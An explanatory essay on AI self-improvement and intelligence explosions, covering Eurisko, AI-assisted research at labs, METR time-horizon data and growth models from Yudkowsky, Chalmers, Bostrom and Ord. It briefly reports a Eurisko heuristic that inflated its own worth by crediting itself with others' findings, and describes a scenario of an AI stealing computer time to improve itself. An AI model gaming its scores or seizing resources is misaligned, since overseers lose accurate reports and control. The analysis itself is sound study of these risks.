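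The warships came from *Traveller*, a science-fiction game with a national tournament in which players spent a trillion credits on a fleet. Lenat had never played it. In 1981 he won the tournament with a fleet that Eurisko had helped design. It had nearly a hundred ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982.

But Eurisko had Lenat's help in doing this. About twice a day, he went through its results, threw out heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. In a 1983 paper he gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won without the other. Some of the program's changes to itself were also not improvements. One new heuristic quickly rose to nearly the highest possible worth, but Lenat discovered that it only looked for valuable findings and added its own name to the list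 of their creators.

Eurisko eventually stopped making progress, as AM had. In a paper with John Seely Brown, Lenat attributed part of AM's early success to a lucky match between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language he had used. A small random change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics, but a similar change to a long heuristic usually produces nonsense. He tried better formats for heuristics, then concluded that such programs needed far more knowledge of the world. In 1984 he began Cyc, an attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in a 2008 blog post. He thought Eurisko could alter its methods at every level but lacked the insight to alter them well, so one improvement seldom led to another. Other researchers could not easily check either account, because Lenat had not published the code.

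Eurisko satisfied the first premise in a small way, since it worked on its own methods and got some real results, but it did not satisfy the second because the gains did not compound.

### How the loop works inside a company

The AI systems that do AI research today don't rewrite themselves. They are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text and then from practice at tasks. Their abilities lie in billions of numbers that training has set, and nobody knows how to make a model generally cleverer by editing those numbers directly. But a model can write the ordinary software that a company uses to train the next model, and it can run the experiments that show which changes help. One turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

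1. People decide what the next model should be better at, and which lines of research deserve computing power.
2. A researcher gives a question to an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run code and use other software, or asks it to suggest experiments.
3. The agent writes the code, tries the idea on a small model, fixes whatever breaks and reports the results.
4. People, increasingly with advice from AI, judge which results to trust and which changes will still help in a much larger model.
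5. The company trains a new model with the changes that survived.
6. Staff test the new model and put it to work on the next round of experiments, often before the public can use it.

The time needed to go around this loop once is its generation time. For a seed AI, it might have been minutes. For a company, it is usually months, because a large training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Shorter rounds of extra training can improve an existing model in between. A company also needs many chips, so it can't do this unnoticed, whereas a small team with a seed AI could have.

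Muehlhauser and Bostrom started their argument from an AI as skilled as people at designing AI systems. In practice, AI took over parts of AI research well before it could do all of it. The question has therefore become which parts machines can do, and how much the remaining parts slow down the rest.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of what AI can do on its own comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the time people need rises. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, though the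 model may need much less time.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI's role in its own development, also describes an acceleration, from an earlier doubling time of seven months to a more recent one of about four.

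The measure nearly ran out of sufficiently long tasks. According to METR (2026), the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, so they cannot distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 50. The November update added much longer tasks, but timing people on these is slow and expensive, so the longest task lengths rely more on estimates. The horizon is also defined by an even chance of success, which is a low standard for someone who has to depend on the work.

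A bigger limitation is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where success is quick to verify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all focused heavily on programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It warned that other abilities may not have accelerated in the same way.

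METR therefore also tried tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so the first result is fairly direct evidence that models still can't do the whole job. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

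### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Time horizons measure how models perform on test tasks. Only the companies can see what AI does in their own research, and Anthropic has published figures on several parts of it. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

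Anthropic also repeats one experiment with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task is a small version of the experimental work in the loop, and Claude is now far better at it than people. However, someone else had already chosen the goal and how to measure it.

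Anthropic's researchers tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research, using 129 moments in real sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic points out that the comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers picked moments when the human choice was known to be poor. The rise between the two models is more informative than either score, and suggests that research judgement is improving, though more slowly than the ability to carry out experiments.

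The most ambitious measurement is a later estimate by Anthropic that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% in February or March. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also judged the comparison of next steps, and it decides which coding sessions count as successful in another Anthropic chart. If Claude rates work like its own too generously, all of these figures are too high, although that alone would not explain their steep rise.

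Staff surveys also have problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

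OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has released less information. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents which run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), a December 2025 OpenAI blog post described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. These statements and test results do not show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

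### Why more code need not mean faster progress

The share of code written by machines does not measure how long the whole project took. Compilers, which turn a programmer's instructions into machine code that a chip can run, have produced nearly all machine code for decades. They made programmers much more productive, but their share could not rise much above 99%, and no runaway progress followed.

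Suppose coding takes up a fraction f of a researcher's time and AI makes it s times as fast. If the researcher does the same mixture of work as before, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. If coding takes half the time and becomes ten times as fast, the job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not provide. A later section discusses how much this matters.

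Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is odd on this arithmetic. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to work out what it implies for the speed of research, observed that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only so far. When coding used to take half the time, the limit is double. Since the amount of code rose much more than that, people must be writing more code for each unit of other work, or AI must be speeding up the other work as well. (Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with some of the modelling.)

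AI is probably doing both extra work and some of the work that people would have had to do anyway. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but the company gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. Such work adds a lot of code and may be valuable without bringing the next model four years closer. AI also speeds up some necessary work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days.

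Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company where AI writes a large share of the code but research has not obviously sped up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was already writing over 75% of the lab's production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but that around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

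In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements could both be true. The News International describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and AI could contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stayed about the same, for instance because each advance takes more work than the last. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. The pace may have changed after the October report, but that report rests on internal measurements, while the interview is a general remark by someone with products to promote. The October finding therefore deserves more weight until Google publishes new figures.

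Counting code or hours saved measures what goes into research. METR instead tried to measure how fast the models improve, working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Over eleven weeks, its team held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

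The team relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

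The doubling is best treated as a rough figure. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Much of the evidence again concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

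Anthropic was cautious in public, reporting in August a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

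Forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their dates because of the doubling. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. In August, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecast depends heavily on a single estimate for a single company. If the true acceleration is 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, such a large revision is much less justified.

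The difference between Anthropic and Google could be real, since companies may use AI differently, or it could come from the measurements. A speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 is small enough that one company could easily miss it and another exaggerate it. In either case, AI is doing a large part of AI research, and the work left to humans still limits the pace. Anthropic argues that this work matters less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and models are now very good at that. It also admits that nobody knows whether present training methods can produce the judgement to choose what is worth trying.

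### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

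Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample made a large majority likely. The interviewers invited 182 people, and they found seven of the participants through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People with no interest in the subject had little reason to accept. The study is therefore better evidence of how informed people reason about automation than of what AI researchers in general believe.

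Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first makes programmers faster, then takes over whole research tasks while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles by itself. One researcher at an AI company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be nearly good enough at AI research. At the last stage, a professor predicted, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process. Participants in four interviews suggested tracking this progress by the length of the software tasks AI can handle, from one or two hours in 2025 to research projects of 40 hours or more. The November 2026 figure of 27 hours is well over halfway to 40, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

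Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten also thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The most common reason given for secrecy was that releasing such a model would help competitors, and the next was that companies would want to use scarce computing power for their own research. A start-up founder argued instead that people overrate secrecy, since the labs have to keep raising billions of dollars and need to show investors growing revenue.

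The participants disagreed most about what follows automation. Nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as its natural consequence, but they differed widely on when it might come and how fast it would be. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at AI companies. Company researchers can see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know something that academics do not. They may also have joined companies that are betting on rapid progress because they already believed in it. Almost all participants favoured making companies more open about what they are doing, but they were divided over red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them.

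## The mathematics of self-reinforcing progress

Even if AI takes over all of AI research, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long the next one takes, both of which Good's argument left open. The equations researchers have proposed can produce anything from a quick halt to infinite ability on a particular date, depending on the values of one or two parameters.

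### The reactor in Chicago

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains in ability to improve itself. He began with the simpler case of the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k stays above 1.

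On 2 December 1942 the reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down 28 minutes later. At that k, one doubling takes about 1,150 rounds of splitting, so the average round lasted about a tenth of a second. The rounds were that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of short-lived fragments. The prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had a k of 0.9946 and could not have kept the reaction going alone. If prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the growth that took 28 minutes would have taken about a second and a half.

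Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy, and he pointed out large differences between the reactor and AI. A capable agent looks for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't try to push a control rod back out. Fermi also knew the physics well enough to calculate that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and nobody can do that calculation for minds. But the reactor does show that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. The same k can produce a doubling time of two minutes or a tenth of a second.

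Yudkowsky then described three scenarios, using k loosely for the returns on cognitive reinvestment:

- Fizzle, with k well below 1. Every further gain takes exponentially more work, so an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w. If it starts with 1,000 units, it gets back 6.908. Reinvesting those raises the return to 6.915, and after that it hardly changes. People can build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve little more than one, and human researchers remain cheaper.
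- Combustion, with k slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up without any single AI mattering much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double every month to every year. People would have some chance to react.
- Explosion, with a prompt k far above 1. An AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on more computers, and puts the gains to use without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time these quick improvements run out, it is clever enough to invent much better hardware.

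The third scenario does not need infinite growth, or even a rising growth rate. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb has a k of about 2.3 and grows exponentially, with very short rounds. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that something growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to model the scenarios but did not build a working model. Researchers would first write down each side's position as a set of growth curves, then put all the positions in a common format, and finally compare the curves with history to estimate probabilities. He expected this to answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions. He was already confident of one answer, that an intelligence explosion would occur, mainly because of evidence from evolution, chess and computing, which the next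 section covers.

### Equal steps or shrinking steps

Chalmers (2010) had already given a simpler condition in *The Singularity*, the proportionality thesis, which assumes proportionate gains. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build another at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

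The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If it fails even slightly, though, the result can be very different. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but the series levels off about 21% above its starting point.

As evidence that the steps would not shrink like this, Chalmers compared Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad has two good objections. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it shows little about what happens after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since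 plenty of people as intelligent as Turing could not have done what he did.

In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a second article called *The Singularity*. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. He also relayed a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher at all teaching, including the teaching of teachers, so superteachers will produce even better teachers and there will be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's paragraph. If it fails, that is because a teacher who is 10% better probably does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains limit what pupils can learn. People who believe in an intelligence explosion have to show that AI design differs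 in these respects.

The proportionality thesis also leaves out time. If each machine takes two years to design the next, 49 generations take 98 years. Chalmers therefore separated the intelligence explosion from what he called a speed explosion, in which computers design faster computers. Either could happen without the other, but they would work especially well together. If each machine is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as its designer, and the first step takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years, however many generations there are.

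### Equations that reach infinity

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had put a speed explosion into equations 25 years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when machines equal to a human computer scientist were for sale and their price was falling. He used two equations:

- The community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows at a rate equal to the money spent on machines multiplied by the computing power that each dollar buys.
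- The computing power that a dollar buys grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. He set the rate so that the original human community would double it every four years.

More researchers make computers cheaper, which in turn allows for more researchers. Solomonoff calculated that the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if annual spending is initially enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community. With a tenth of that money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years, so a hundredfold cut in spending delays infinity by only about 17 years. He didn't believe the community would actually become infinite, and warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought a hundredfold expansion in about 11 years was very likely, which would be like presenting people with relativity, cars, nuclear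 weapons and computers in a single year.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power as chips improve. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite at a definite date. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) reduces this to one equation, in which a quantity grows at a rate equal to itself raised to some power. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 makes the quantity infinite in a finite time.

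According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He thought it more plausible that the rate of growth equals the quantity multiplied by its own logarithm, which gives extremely fast growth but never infinity.

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because engineers produce the doublings and faster engineers should produce them faster. If people need 18 months to double computing speed, researchers who run on the computers they are improving should need 18 months, then nine, then four and a half, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months.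 He did not believe the figure, but he thought Moore's law would speed up unless chips happened to become much harder to improve just as AI took over the work.

Bostrom brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* in 2014. In his equation, which Thorstad reproduces, the rate of change of intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much of that effort is needed to raise its intelligence by one unit.

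If the system does the work of improving itself, its optimisation power grows with its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, the result is exponential growth, possibly at a modest rate. Bostrom's most dramatic example also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by a further unit. In this example, people alone would double the system's ability every 18 months. Counting from the point when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as people do, its ability doubles after 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nearly all the doublings happen in the last few days.

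Bostrom used Moore's law to support the claim that recalcitrance falls. If roughly constant effort produces regular doublings, each further unit of computing power must be getting easier to add. The algebra is correct, but Thorstad objects that the effort put into chips rose enormously. Without the assumption of constant effort, the example does not imply growth to infinity.

### The modern model

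Recent mathematical models replace intelligence with the efficiency of AI software, which is easier to measure. This efficiency, A, doubles when the same computing power can do twice as much AI work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give one way to measure A, which is to track the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better methods cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

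The model builds on an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord describes how later researchers adapted it to AI in three steps.

1. Progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on how far the technology has already come:

   dA/dt = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A grows. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers get in each other's way or discover the same things. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, a fixed team's percentage rate of progress falls by about 24% each time A doubles.

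2. When AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on A too. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A as long as the number of chips stays the same.

3. Putting this into the first equation gives

   dA/dt = c × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

   and c is a constant.

This is Moravec's equation again, so the critical value of p is 1. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than 1. This r is the returns to research effort, the number of times A doubles in the long run when the research effort doubles once. If r is 1.5, doubling the number of AI researchers eventually yields one and a half doublings of efficiency, hence more than twice as many researchers for the next round. If r is 0.75, each round adds less than the one before. (Ord's paper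 uses the letter r for the exponent, called p here. The two numbers are on the same side of 1 but are otherwise different.)

In an example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. A starts out growing at a rate of ln 2 per year, which would double it every year if the rate stayed the same. Each time A doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which raises the growth rate by about 52%, but new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the raised rate by 24%. Together, these effects make the growth rate about 15% higher. The first doubling takes about 0.93 years, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before: 0.81 years, then 0.71, then 0.62. These times shrink fast enough to have a finite total, 1/(0.2 × ln 2), or about 7.2 years, at which point A goes to infinity in the model.

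If ideas instead get harder to find twice as quickly, β is 0.8 and r is 0.75. The first doubling takes 1.07 years, not much longer than before, but each later one takes 15% longer than the last. Growth never stops, because the equation contains no ceiling, but it keeps slowing. The table compares these two cases with the one in between, keeping λ at 0.6.

| β | r | p | First doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings (about 1 million times) |
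|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 years | 5.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.07 years | 21.6 years | 108 years |

Someone watching only the first year could hardly tell these cases apart. The next section discusses the evidence on whether the real r is above or below 1.

Ord points out that the model describes a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but not cleverer. AI that could also make itself more intelligent would probably do so when that was more effective than adding researchers, so the model may underestimate the acceleration. It may also overestimate it, because it assumes that research can go on indefinitely with the same chips and no people.

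Cunningham and colleagues allow for more complicated cases. They trace every path by which better software speeds up software progress, and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes. They multiply the elasticities along each path and add up the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and chips don't grow. In the worked example, the direct path from existing software to new software contributes 0.6. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that this 0.5% gain makes research 0.6% more productive. The path through AI's abilities contributes another 0.6, for a total of 1.2, the same as p.

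These elasticities can change as AI advances. The path through AI's abilities weakens if research runs short of experimental computing power, data or human judgement. A total above 1 today therefore means that progress is accelerating now, but the acceleration could stop long before superintelligence. Even full automation of research is not enough for an explosion if the total remains below 1.

### Why the length of each round matters

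Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed in August 2026 that infinity is much harder to reach than these equations suggest, for two separate reasons.

The first concerns the form of the equation. When the growth rate is A raised to a power, all growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. Ord asked whether this holds for other formulas. The date is found by adding up the time that each small gain in A takes, and there is an asymptote if the total is finite. With Kurzweil's formula, in which the growth rate is A multiplied by its logarithm, the total is infinite, so A remains finite on every date even though it grows far faster than exponentially. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7, 168, 1.1 million and 27 million billion after one, two, three and four units of time.

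Such a formula could be realistic. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A, their total output is proportional to A times log A. But Ord admits that only a narrow range of formulas behave this way, and that a little duplicated effort or a few harder ideas would push progress out of that range.

His second reason matters more. The equations treat feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately sped up the search for the next one. In practice a model cannot help design its successor until it exists, so progress comes in rounds, each lasting one generation time. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions. If every round takes six months, there are 20 rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end, however large the additions get. A therefore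 has no asymptote if the generation time is fixed, or if it shrinks but never falls below some minimum, such as a day.

In the continuous form of the worked example, A becomes infinite after 7.2 years. If the same growth comes in six-month rounds, with each round's progress based on the software available at its start, A has grown only about 700-fold by then. It passes 600,000 times its starting level after ten years and keeps accelerating, but it never becomes infinite.

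Ord proves that there is an asymptote only if two conditions are both met. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up without limit. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the times add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote no matter how much A grows in each round. If the times shrink only slightly faster than that, even tiny, diminishing gains are enough, as long as they still add up without limit. Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's series, in which each round takes half as long as the last, easily meet the first condition.

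Real generation times are unlikely to pass it. Ord mentions rounds that take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around a fixed model, but he expects the gains from these to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times, but probably not to zero.

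Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, assuming each round still improves A by the same percentage. Finally, the improvements run out and A levels off. Since the second phase depends on shrinking generation times, Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report theirs.

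### What an infinite result means

A singularity in a model is a date at which some quantity becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen to real AI. The usual claim is that the curve will fit for a while, perhaps over an enormous range of ability, until some factor the equation leaves out becomes dominant. The date is an upper limit on how long the equation can stay true. We can't infer from it what will replace the equation or how capable AI will be by then. Growth might stop at the physical limits of computing, or much earlier, at the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data.

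In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to past world population figures, and it reached infinity in 2026. The curve matched a long stretch of history quite well, and population grew very quickly for some years afterwards, but birth rates then fell, and there are now a little over 8 billion people. Thorstad uses this example to show that accelerating growth often slows down.

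It also matters which quantity goes to infinity. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them can rise to infinity, but this only means its success rate has reached 100%. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model could do tasks of the kind METR tests, at any length, with perfect reliability. The model might still be bad at other things, or use far more computing power than a better model would.

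Whether AI progress is faster than exponential can also depend on the choice of scale. The strength of chess programs has risen roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, which is logarithmic. Measured by the odds of winning, the same progress is exponential. Taking a logarithm does not change whether progress has an asymptote, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

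These problems make an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, many people would conclude that it was heading for an asymptote. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without one. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the curve's whole future course, and measurements over a few months or years cover only a small part of it. An exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but not proof.

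For most practical purposes, the speed of progress matters more than whether the curve has a vertical asymptote. With λ at 0.6 and the same initial growth rate, progress diverges after about 50 years if r is 1.05 and never diverges if r is 0.95. But the two cases reach a thousandfold improvement after 9.1 and 11.2 years respectively, a small difference for anyone trying to prepare. Ord makes a similar point. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, there would be no mathematical explosion, but people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

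## Whether returns diminish: evolution, economies and software

The longest early argument about whether AI's gains would compound was between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI. They debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI later published the whole exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly improving itself from insignificance to enormous power.

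### One system or a whole economy

They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments in history could match its impact or risk. Hanson even expected a huge acceleration in growth. He counted four past jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and thought that after the next one the world economy might double every week to every month.

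Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought there was a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries. He argued that few investors would believe this business plan, and that a similar claim about an AI deserved the same doubt. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding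 in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

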